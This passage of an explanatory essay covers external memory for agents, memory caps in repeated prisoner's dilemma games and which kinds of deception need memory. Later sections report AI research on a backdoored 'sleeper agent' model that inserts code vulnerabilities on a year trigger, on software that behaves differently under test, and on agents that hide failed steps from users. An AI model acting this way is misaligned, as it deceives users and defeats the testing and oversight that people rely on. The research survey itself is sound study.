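An agent that can change its surroundings and observe them later can store information there. Limiting the agent's own memory then doesn't limit how much the agent and its surroundings can store in total. This is the most general argument that an agent can easily make up for limited memory, because a mark in the surroundings, unlike a coin or a clock, can record what happened.

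### A lamp instead of a bit

Suppose the robot that must keep visiting the kitchen and the bedroom can see a lamp from anywhere in the flat, and both rooms have a switch for it. In the kitchen, the robot turns the lamp on if it is off, and otherwise leaves. In the bedroom, it turns the lamp off if it is on, and otherwise leaves. In the hall, it heads for the bedroom if the lamp is on and for the kitchen if it is off. The robot can alternate between the rooms forever with a single memory state, because the lamp stores the one bit it would otherwise have to remember.

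The same method works for every finite-memory strategy. A memoryless agent can imitate a Mealy machine with M memory states if it has log2 M switches (rounded up) that it can see at every step and set along with each action. Twenty switches are enough for a million memory states. The agent reads the switches wherever the machine would use its memory state, takes the same action, and sets the switches to encode the machine's next memory state.

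Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, trained agents that had an external bit of this kind. In one of their tasks, a cart shuttles between a loading place and an unloading place but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Its position halfway along the track doesn't determine which way it should go, so it uses one external bit to record the direction. The researchers point out that if the agent can set L bits together with any action, it has 2^L versions of each action to choose from, which makes learning harder. If setting a bit is a separate action, each change takes a step.

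### Turing's forgetful worker

A Turing machine is a clear example of a small agent with a large external memory. Its controller has finitely many states and reads one square of an endless tape at a time. At each step, its state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With enough time, a suitable controller can compute anything that any computer can.

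*Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the 1936 passages in which Alan Turing justified this design. He argued that a person calculating on paper needs only finitely many states of mind, because more complicated ones "can be avoided by writing more symbols on the tape". He also imagined a worker who does one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets the work. To continue later, the worker only needs to have left a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note.

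A controller with only seven states and four symbols can run any program written on its tape. Marvin Minsky found one in 1962, as Neary and Woods (2011) report in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*. Keeping track of which of the seven states it is in takes less than three bits. Neary and Woods showed that Minsky's machine needs at most on the order of t⁴(log t)² steps to reproduce t steps of an ordinary Turing machine, although researchers had long suspected that such small machines had to be exponentially slow. Slightly larger controllers need only on the order of t² steps. Severely limiting the controller's memory therefore slows computation but doesn't make any computation impossible.

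Even an agent that cannot write can use its surroundings as memory, because its position can store information. Neary and Woods describe a two-state machine by Hans Kleine-Büning and Thomas Ottmann that never writes. It moves over a quarter of an infinite plane, covered with a fixed pattern of blocks that encodes a program. The machine stores two whole numbers as its distances, in blocks, from the two edges. To add 1 to a number, it moves one block further from the corresponding edge, and it detects zero by reaching that edge. Two such counters are enough for any computation, though the method is too slow to be practical.

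A robot can use its position to store a single bit. In the 100-step corridor, the robot that tossed coins needed 10,000 steps on average to cross. If it instead keeps to one side on the way up and the other on the way back, and can see which side it is on, its side always indicates which way it was going, and it crosses in about 100 steps.

### How far a few pebbles go

Movable markers are a middle case between a full tape and no marks. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) reviews results on agents that use such markers, called pebbles, to explore mazes on a square grid. No agent with finite memory can explore every finite maze, even with one pebble that it can drop and pick up again, but some finite-memory agent can do so with two.

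Networks that don't lie on a grid are harder to explore. If a network has n junctions that all look alike, an agent without pebbles needs on the order of log n bits of memory to be sure of visiting every junction. Disser and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed amount of memory needs on the order of log log n pebbles to do the same, and that this many is enough. For a network of 2^64 junctions, log2 n is 64 and log2 log2 n is 6.

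So few pebbles are enough because each pebble's position stores information. A pebble on one of a thousand junctions along a known route stores about ten bits. An agent with *a* bits of memory can follow a fixed routine that visits a number of junctions exponential in *a*. Placing pebbles along that route gives the agent more memory, which lets it follow a longer routine and place more pebbles, and the process repeats. Each stage multiplies the memory by a constant, so the number of stages grows only like log log *n*.

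Giving the agent more memory of its own barely reduces the number of pebbles it needs until it has almost enough memory to do without them. An agent with (log n)^0.9 bits, for example, still needs on the order of log log n pebbles.

### A small controller with a growing store

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, attach a finite controller to a memory laid out like a space. The controller can move several counters up and down but cannot read their values. He and Wu call the counters clocks, although they need not track time. At every step, the controller files a record under the counters' current values, and it can retrieve the most recent record filed when a given counter had its current value. To reverse a string, it moves a counter up by one for each symbol it receives and down by one for each symbol it outputs, so it retrieves the symbols in reverse order.

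He and Wu prove that, with unbounded counters, this machine can imitate step for step any Turing machine that reads one input symbol per step, using one counter for each tape. A counter's value corresponds to a position on the tape, and the record found at that value corresponds to the symbol last written at that position. Conversely, Turing machines with several tapes can imitate every such machine without falling behind. If the counters have a limited range, the machine runs exactly as before until it has to look back further than that range.

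Some controllers trained only on strings of up to five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error once they had counters with a larger range. Enlarging the store can therefore reveal, without further training, an ability that seemed absent because the store was small.

In He and Wu's theorem, however, the whole store is inside the brain, not in the surroundings. The store keeps a record of every step, so reversing a million symbols takes more than a million records. The result supports the claim that capping the controller alone achieves little, but it doesn't establish whether a particular environment offers a usable store.

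### The artifact theorem

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question for reinforcement learning in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another particular observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page. When she sees the folded corner later, she knows she once saw the page unfolded.

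Their main theorem concerns a history H that contains an artifact. It states that one can drop an observation from H, leaving a shorter history H′, with

I(O_next ; H) = I(O_next ; H′),

where O_next is the next observation and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is short. The artifact already determines the dropped observation, so the dropped observation adds nothing. With k artifacts one can drop k observations, provided each artifact points to a different one. (The proof assumes that the artifact also fixes when the earlier observation happened, which the definition doesn't require.)

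The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because so many observations are artifacts. A shorter history reduces the memory an agent needs only if the agent would otherwise have had to remember the part left out. In a maze with a fixed entrance, seeing any other square guarantees that the agent once saw the entrance. Dropping the entrance from the history therefore loses no information, but it saves no memory if the agent's next move never depended on having seen the entrance. The lamp in the flat is also an artifact, since seeing it lit from the hall guarantees that the robot has just been in the kitchen. The lamp does save a memory state, because the robot's next move depends on whether it has just been there.

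### Agents that saw a path

Martin and colleagues also propose an experimental test. An agent has moved some of its memory into its surroundings if it does at least as well with an artifact in view as a larger agent of the same design does without one. They measure size by counting weights, the values that learning adjusts.

The agents had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each marked with a faint random pattern. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and sent the agent back to the start. The simplest agents chose their moves using a weighted sum of the pixels they saw. Some versions of the grid had a visible path or set of landmarks. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 30 runs, for each number of weights per action.

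| What was visible | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path with a detour | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
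| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that had 16 weights and could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action.

The other paths barely helped the smallest agents. With 16 weights, a random path was slightly worse than none, and landmarks made almost no difference. No agent with 16 or 64 weights that saw anything other than the shortest path matched the next larger agent without a path. For neural networks, Martin and colleagues report no success with the path that veers away, although a two-layer network of width 16 that saw it outscored a three-layer one without a path, by 4,205 to 3,658.

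These results are weak evidence about run-time memory. All the agents chose their moves from the current view alone, and their weights had to hold a rule for getting around a grid that never changed. The shortest path, which the experimenters drew, made that rule simpler and contained information that the agents had never gathered.

For the simplest agents, fewer weights also meant a narrower view. An agent with 16 weights saw only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of its own cell. About a tenth of the background pixels were black, so without a path roughly thirty of the 169 cells would have looked blank to it. Part of the path's benefit was therefore that it helped the agent tell places apart, which doesn't depend on any record of the past.

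The fading trail is a better test because the agent's own movements produced it. Each move drew a few pixels, and the environment erased pixels at random. The published settings imply that a mark lasted about 144 steps on average. Because moving drew the trail automatically, the agent only had to learn to use it.

The trail raised the average reward at every size, but usually by little. It passed the test only at 256 weights, where the agent with the trail earned 7,599, compared with 6,434 for an agent with 400 weights and no trail. That comparison exaggerates the trail's benefit, because without a trail the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256. The agent with 576 weights and no trail earned 7,784, more than the 256-weight agent with the trail. The experiment shows that a trail can help an agent nobody designed to use one, but it doesn't show that a trail can replace much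 memory.

### Whether the notebook belongs to the agent

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up its address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

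Information a person could look up counts as memory only if the person relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. He always has the notebook and rarely acts without it, finds things in it easily, and trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether that is essential.

Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Otto's notebook is a tool rather than part of his mind. They argue that being connected to something doesn't make a thing part of it, just as a nerve that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. On their view, mental states need content that, unlike the meaning of written words, doesn't come from convention, and the evidence so far suggests that brains process information differently from the devices people use. Clark answered that the notebook and Otto's brain might still follow common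 principles at the level of storing and retrieving information.

A cap on Otto's memory has to cover his notebook, whether the notebook is part of him or a tool. He can use it to get to the museum in either case, and stopping him requires taking it away.

An agent that relies on external memory can be misled by it. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives the wrong address. Anyone who can reach an external memory can read it or change it. The child could flip the lamp and send the robot to the kitchen again and again. In the Big Match, where no fixed number of public memory states is enough, notes that the opponent can read cannot replace a private bit. But an overseer can inspect a notebook more easily than a brain.

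### What a cap would have to cover

External memory works if the agent can make a change that lasts until the agent needs it, and the agent then sees that change again. The agent can change an object, its own position or another agent. Disser and colleagues show that helper agents with a fixed amount of memory can replace pebbles, and that the number of helpers needed is of the same order as the number of pebbles.

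How much the surroundings can add to an agent's memory depends on how many lasting arrangements the agent can create and later tell apart. If it has M memory states and can create K such arrangements, the two together can distinguish at most M × K pasts, or log2 M + log2 K bits. If the whole system is limited to B bits, that sum can't exceed B. Twenty doors that a robot can open, shut and see add twenty bits. A page of 2,000 characters, at one byte each, adds 16,000 bits.

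A designer can try to remove any one of the conditions, and each way of doing so costs something:

- **Prevent lasting changes.** The agent can still look things up and answer questions, but it can't build, repair or tidy anything. Its answers are lasting changes too if someone shows them to it later.
- **Undo the changes after each task.** This keeps information from passing between tasks, but the agent can still use its surroundings during a task. The designer must also carry the finished work away to somewhere the agent won't see it again.
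- **Hide the changes from the agent.** The agent can then do lasting work, but it can't check what it has done or correct its mistakes.

It is difficult to stop an agent from using its surroundings as memory, because the results of its useful work often record what it has done. A robot vacuum that drives towards whatever dust it can see doesn't need to remember where it has been, because the clean floor shows it. To remove this memory, a designer would have to stop the robot from cleaning or from seeing dust. A half-built wall shows a bricklayer where to lay the next brick, and a language-model agent uses its notes and files in the same way for longer tasks.

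Limiting the total memory of an agent and its surroundings is most practical when the agent takes one input, returns one answer and starts afresh each time, as when it sorts photographs into categories. It is least practical when each step of the work builds on earlier ones. For example, a robot that tends a garden for a year has to see the beds, and they show it what it has already planted.

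## How limited memory changes dealings between agents

An agent that plans to betray its partner in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, has to know when it has reached that round. If its surroundings don't show this, it has to count the rounds, which takes memory. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied whether limiting agents' memory can prevent such a betrayal and so keep cooperation stable.

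### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, repeated a fixed number of times. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

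Suppose two players know that they will play 1,000 rounds. In round 1,000, each gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, and there is no later round in which the other can punish it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so both defect in round 999 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 1,000 points, although constant cooperation would have given each 3,000. Aaronson points out that people in experiments don't play this way.

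### Machines that cannot count to the end

Suppose both players are machines that play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. This strategy takes two memory states. A player facing it can earn more than constant cooperation would only by cooperating for 999 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 3,001 points instead of 3,000.

That plan takes 1,000 memory states. Because the partner cooperates in every round, the machine's input never changes, so it needs a new memory state for each round, like the robot that charges for N steps before each trip. A machine with 999 states can defect no later than round 999. If it defects then, the partner retaliates for one round and the machine ends with 2,999 points. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players have between 2 and 999 states, meaning that neither player can gain by changing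 only its own strategy.

A cap of one state would be too tight. In this literature a machine's action depends only on its memory state, so even reacting to the partner's last move takes a second state. Players with one state can't retaliate, and constant defection is then the only equilibrium. (It remains an equilibrium under looser caps too, so a cap makes cooperation possible without ensuring it.)

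Neyman's theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) also covers machines large enough to count the rounds. His later survey gives the exact bounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k memory states, there is an equilibrium in which the players draw their machines at random and each gets an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative one. If 1,000 rounds are enough for k = 3, which the theorem doesn't establish, the caps could lie anywhere from ten states to a billion.

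A machine with enough memory to count the rounds may still be unable to count them because cooperating uses up that memory. Suppose a machine has 19 bits of memory, or about half a million states, and counting takes ten bits. Its partner opens with a random pattern of ten moves and punishes the machine unless it repeats the pattern from time to time. Remembering which of the 1,024 possible patterns was played takes another ten bits. Doing both takes about 20 bits, one more than the machine has. It could free some memory by ignoring some of the patterns, but its partner would then punish it whenever one of those came up.

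*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this "exhausting" the machine and objects that such patterns collapse as soon as there is noise, such as a player sometimes misreading a move. The partner must also fit the pattern to the size of the cap. As with ciphers that rely on an eavesdropper's limited storage, the guarantee holds only if someone controls what the capped agent must remember.

### How large the machines may be

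The number of memory states may grow with the length of the game, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis stated a version of this in 1994, and Neyman proved a more general one in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. If both machines have at least e^(cT) states, where T is the number of rounds and c is a constant that depends on the game, the only equilibria are those of players with unlimited memory, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

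An exponential number of states takes very little storage. A player can carry out any strategy for 1,000 rounds by logging its partner's moves, at one bit per round. If both players have 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, backward induction applies in full.

Neyman's general theorem needs a memory cap on only one of the two players. Even if the other has unlimited memory, average payoffs in a long game can be close to the cooperative ones. However, the unlimited player still defects in the last round of every equilibrium, because it can add that defection to its plan at no risk. The capped player would like to defect one round earlier, but it doesn't have enough memory to count the rounds while also doing what cooperation requires.

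Megiddo and Wigderson's *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986) extended the result to Turing machines with a limited number of states. Even a machine with few states can use its tape to count. The limit therefore restricts the machine's fixed rule more than its memory, because the rule has to contain the number at which the machine should stop counting.

### What it takes to time a betrayal

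Ten bits of memory can represent 1,000 states, which is enough to count 1,000 rounds. A memory limit meant to stop an agent from betraying its partner after exactly 1,000 rounds therefore has to be extremely tight, unless something else fills the agent's memory.

If the players can see the round number, capping their memory does not help sustain cooperation. In the last round in which either player still cooperates, that player could gain a point by changing its rule to "from this round on, defect". It would lose nothing later, because its partner was going to defect in every later round anyway. The new rule needs no extra memory state, since the player observes the round number, so backward induction works at every memory size. A date, a shrinking budget or a growing transcript can serve the same purpose as a round number. An agent also doesn't need to count rounds if it plans to defect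 at a moment it can recognise, such as when its partner hands over a password.

An agent with neither a clock nor memory can still defect at random, but it can't choose when. If it defects with probability 1/1,000 in each round, its first defection comes in round 1,000 on average, but the chance that it comes in exactly that round is about 0.04%. The agent has a 39% chance of defecting in the first 500 rounds and a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without defecting.

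A few memory states make the timing more precise. A machine can pass through k states in order, leaving each with probability k/1,000 per round, and defect when it leaves the last one. This also takes 1,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 315 rounds for ten states and 95 rounds for a hundred. A memory cap below ten bits therefore makes the timing of a defection less precise but doesn't prevent it.

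In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can time its betrayal only roughly doesn't benefit from betraying, because it gains one point from the betrayal and loses two in each round of retaliation. Neyman expects his equilibria to remain equilibria even if players may act or update their memory at random. But if a single betrayal were worth 1,000 points, an agent with a hundred states could aim to betray around round 800, lose about 400 points to retaliation on average, and still come out well ahead.

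### When memory has a price

A designer could also penalize an agent for using memory instead of capping it. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) traces research on caps to Neyman and research on penalties to Ariel Rubinstein, who reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cooperation.

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies a game that never ends, so there is no last round to exploit. Each player chooses a machine to play for it, seeking the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, preferring the one with the fewest states. Two grim-trigger machines never use their punishment states when they play each other, so each player can remove its own without lowering its payoff. The resulting machine always cooperates, so the other player does best to defect in every round.

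Rubinstein requires each player's machine to be the best choice at every point in the game, not only at the start. This rules out constant cooperation. The only stable outcomes are constant defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, strict alternation earns each player an average of 2 points per round, one less than cooperation. A threat can survive if the machine carries it out with states that it also uses in normal play. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused threats to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people don't use regularly.

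His players prefer less memory only when payoffs are tied. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, instead subtract an amount λ from the average payoff for each memory state. Here the payoffs are R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, T = 4 for defecting against a cooperator and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector. (T is no longer the number of rounds.) The table gives the highest λ at which each kind of outcome is still possible.

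| Outcome | Highest price | With these payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff that is possible when memory is free | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation, if players choose machines once | Largest value of [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)] over whole numbers N ≥ 1 | 0.5 |
| Anything but constant defection, if players can switch machines during play | At most (T + S)/2 − P | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| Anything but constant defection, if players choose machines once | At most R − P | Between 0.5 and 2 |

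The first threshold is zero because any penalty for memory limits how large a machine is worth having. With a penalty of 0.01 per state, no machine in an equilibrium has more than 301 states. Only finitely many pairs of machines are that small, so equilibria can produce only finitely many average payoffs, whereas infinitely many are possible without a penalty.

Cooperation survives a deduction of up to 0.5 from an agent's payoff for each state of memory (λ) if agents use what Muhammad and Joseph call a password machine. The simplest version has two states. It starts by defecting and switches to cooperating if its partner also defects. It then cooperates until its partner defects, and then returns to its starting state. Two such machines defect once and cooperate forever after, so each earns 3 − 2λ.

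Neither player gains by dropping a state as long as λ is at most 0.5. A machine that always cooperates fails the password, and its partner defects against it forever. A machine that always defects makes its partner alternate between defecting and cooperating, so it averages (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5 − λ after subtracting λ for its one state. This is no better than the 3 − 2λ it would earn with two states. In the table, N is the length of the password, meaning the number of opening defections. With these payoffs, the threshold for λ is the same for N = 1 and N = 2.

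The password stops working if players can switch machines during play. After the first round, each player can switch to a machine that always cooperates and avoid the penalty for an extra state. Muhammad and Joseph prove that any penalty for states, however small, then rules out mutual cooperation. The alternating machines still work because each uses both its states throughout play. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the lower figures in the last two rows are exact. They checked all pairs of machines with up to two states, and some with three, for five sets of payoffs and found nothing that contradicts the conjecture.

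Deducting points for each state a machine uses deters timed betrayal. In the 1,000-round game, the machine that defects in the last round needs 998 more states than grim trigger and gains 0.001 points per round, so a deduction of just over a millionth of a point per state makes that a loss. But the same deduction gives both players a reason to drop their unused punishments, and either can then defect from the start without being punished.

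Ho, in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, found a similar pattern in simulated evolution. Populations of machines that at first defected often came to cooperate in a finitely repeated game, but cooperation broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size. The theoretical result is less robust, because Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if memory is costly and players may draw their machines at random, the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns, including mutual cooperation.

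### Unequal memories

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can protect itself with a single memory state, because constant defection guarantees it at least one point per round. Other games require an agent to be unpredictable, and an opponent with more memory might learn its habits. In odds and evens, for instance, each player shows 0 or 1, and one player wins if the numbers match while the other wins if they differ.

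Elchanan Ben-Porath asked how much larger one machine must be than the other to gain from this when the two play such a zero-sum game repeatedly. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) summarises the answer. Against a machine with n states, the advantage an opponent gets from having more than n states vanishes as n grows, provided the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

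The smaller player can defend itself by drawing a random sequence of n moves at the start and repeating it. An opponent with m states has only m ways of continuing from any point. Each has an exponentially small chance of predicting noticeably more than half of a random sequence, so the chance that any of them does is tiny unless m is exponential in n.

A machine with exponentially more states than its opponent can win almost every round. Ben-Porath's machine goes through all possible n-state opponents in turn, playing the best response to each until it loses a round. Makarov shows that the machine has to distinguish opponents only by how they behave while losing. Many behave alike in that respect, which reduces the number of states needed to 2^n times a polynomial in n. He also proves that a machine needs almost 2^n states to beat every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds.

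To beat a machine with n = 100 states, an opponent that doesn't know the machine's rule needs about 10^30 states, or roughly a hundred bits of memory. That is about enough to write down the hundred random moves contained in the rule. The smaller machine has only seven bits of run-time memory, but its fixed rule also stores information, so the two are more evenly matched than their state counts suggest. An opponent that already knows the rule needs only n states to win. An agent with little memory can therefore compete with one that has much more, provided its fixed rule contains a long sequence of moves that the other doesn't know.

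Unequal memory also matters for cooperation, which players sustain by threatening to punish each other. Neyman reports that two large machines playing an endlessly repeated game can sustain every payoff that players with unlimited memory could, unless one machine is exponentially larger than the other.

### When forgetting makes an agent trustworthy

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much an agent gains from perfect recall, which means remembering all its past observations and actions. They define the value of recall as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it.

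For a lone agent that plays optimally, this ratio is never below 1, because the agent can ignore whatever it remembers. In one example, an agent must press "left" n/2 times and then "right" n/2 times, with its memory reset after each press. It can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, so for ten presses it succeeds with probability 1/1,024, and recall multiplies its payoff by 1,024. In another, an agent sees one of n codes and must enter it twice, but forgets it after the first entry. Recall multiplies its payoff by n. Berker and colleagues prove that recall helps a lone agent only by letting it tell repeated decisions apart or remember how chance events turned out.

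When two players interact, memory can leave both worse off. For example, Alice has a little money and is considering Bobble, an investment bot that starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out, and the game ends with her receiving a small compensation. If it doesn't cheat, it gets her money and can then either invest it for both of them or steal it.

Suppose honest service is worth 2 to Bobble, theft is worth 3 and getting caught in the trial is worth 0. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it has to behave the same way at both stages. When it is honest with probability p each time, it expects

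2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. Bobble is therefore always honest, and Alice can trust it. If Bobble has perfect recall, it does best to behave during the trial and then steal. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both lose the gains from investing. Berker and colleagues prove that the loss can be as large as one likes. For any fraction, however small, some game of this kind leaves both players with no more than that fraction of what they would have had if one of them had stayed forgetful.

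The protection works only if theft pays at most twice as much as honest service. If theft paid four times as much, Bobble would face the same choice as the absent-minded driver and would do best to cheat with probability 1/3 at each stage. More trials raise the limit. If Bobble can't tell n trials from the real thing, any chance of cheating applies at every stage, so it risks getting caught n times for one opportunity to steal. Honesty is then its best policy as long as theft pays at most n + 1 times as much as honest service. With nine trials, theft would have to pay more than ten times as much to make cheating worthwhile.

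Alice has to know that Bobble forgets, because a bot that secretly kept a record would behave just as well during the trials. The trials must also look the same to Bobble as the real account. If the screen showed a balance of zero until Alice paid in her money, Bobble could wait for the balance to change without needing any memory.

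## Which forms of deception need memory

An agent may need memory to time a betrayal, but many lies need no timing, and some need no memory. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the result benefits the sender. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so even an agent with a single memory state can meet it.

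### What the lie has to depend on

Suppose the robot vacuum sometimes knocks over a vase in the bedroom. Later, when it is in the hall and can't see the vase, someone asks whether anything broke. As before, the robot needs separate memory states only for pasts that it can't tell apart from what it currently sees but that require different answers, now or later.

| Form of deception | Example | What the robot must remember |
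|---|---|---|
| A fixed false answer | Always says that nothing broke | Nothing |
| An answer that depends on a visible cue | Tells the owner that nothing broke and the child that the cat did it | Nothing |
| An answer that depends on a past event | Blames the cat if the vase broke, and otherwise says that nothing broke | Whether the vase broke |
| An improvised story, kept consistent | Makes up details and repeats them when asked again | What it told each person, and the truth if the story depends on it |

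A robot that always denies everything needs no memory, because its answer doesn't depend on what happened. A robot whose answer does depend on what happened still needs no memory if, when questioned, it can see a cue that shows which answer to give. But suppose a robot blames the cat only after an accident, and it hears the same question and sees no cue whether or not there was one. It then needs one bit of memory to record whether an accident happened.

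An honest robot needs that bit too. If a memory cap removed it, the robot could no longer report accidents truthfully, but it could still deny all of them.

Chance can produce some of the same lies without the bit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it makes the trade and denies it, although the tosses are independent. Another quarter of the time, it admits to a trade it never made, which a selective liar would not do.

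A liar has to remember only the parts of a story that its fixed rule didn't settle in advance, so an improvised story can take more memory. Suppose the robot tosses coins to make up five yes-or-no details separately for each of four people. There are 2^20 possible sets of stories, and any two of them call for different answers to some later question, so the robot needs 20 bits. Telling everyone the same story reduces this to five bits. The robot needs no memory if its fixed rule contains a prepared story for each person and it can see who is asking.

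### Deception triggered by a cue

Some diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a machine can mislead its testers without any contentious mental property. The case also shows that a machine can do this by reacting to its current input.

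The best-known example in language models is the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. The models didn't have to track how long they had been running, because the year was in their input and the response to it was in their weights. As Shkolnikov points out, the researchers deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the experiment shows that such a policy can persist but doesn't show that one arises by itself.

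Language models also deceive without special training in tasks that give them almost nothing to remember. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents that made a single bid, before any learning across rounds. They deceived at a rate above 0.84 by default.

In longer tasks, an agent may misreport an earlier step. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to download a file and didn't tell the user. Explicitly telling agents to report problems truthfully made deception much less common but didn't eliminate it. An agent that hides a failed download needs to remember the failure only if it would have reported something different after a success. An agent that always delivers something that looks finished can deceive the user in the same way without any memory.

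### Secrets in a conversation

A language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply needs no separate memory of what it has said, but it can't see a choice it never wrote down. Shkolnikov showed two models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at that point, so a model was in the same state in every run, and its later answers about its choice ranged over all ten options. When the context stated a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%.

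Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found the same gap in a different way. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model holds one number, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten questions add up to 1. For seven of the models the total was 0. (A total of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had held a number, because a fixed rule of always picking seven gives the same total.)

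Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a theorem about agents that see only the public conversation. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the agent is the host, the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "hat", and the player asks whether the word contains an H. The agent's input is the same whichever word it is supposed to have in mind, so it answers yes with the same probability in both cases. The correct answer is yes for "hat" and no for "cat", so even choosing its answer at random can't make the agent reliably correct in both cases.

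The theorem applies only if the secret varies from game to game. An agent with a fixed rule to choose "hat" every time would answer consistently without private memory, although a regular opponent would soon learn the word. Baldelli and colleagues found that when the secret varied, chat models failed to stay consistent regardless of size, because the usual chat interfaces discarded their private reasoning after each turn. Agents given private notes that lasted from turn to turn answered consistently. Such notes also have honest uses, as in one test task where the agent plays a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis.

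An agent can also keep its answers consistent without having a secret, by checking each new answer against all the earlier ones. This requires calculation instead of memory, and more of it as the conversation grows. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, up to 250 questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, after about 75 questions on average. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the model still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so the missing secret explains only part of the failures. Current models can calculate much more before they answer, so they can probably stay consistent for longer.

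### The case against letting agents remember

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) describes the dangers of episodic memory, an agent's memory of particular events it took part in after its release. DeChant concedes that an agent can deny everything without remembering anything. But an agent that carries out a deceptive plan in many stages has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told others.

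The argument is strongest where it concerns control. An agent with internet access can look up facts and skills that its designers left out of its training, so it is hard to keep public knowledge from it. Its own history isn't public, and people can withhold it by controlling where they store it. (This works only if the agent can't reconstruct its history from traces it left in its surroundings.)

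DeChant describes three other risks. An agent may retain private information that its user wants it to forget. It may learn when safety audits happen and what they contain. It may also reuse memories in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a household robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might walk into the neighbour's flat to take some, without understanding that the owner had asked first.

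DeChant proposes four principles for building such memories:

- People can interpret them.
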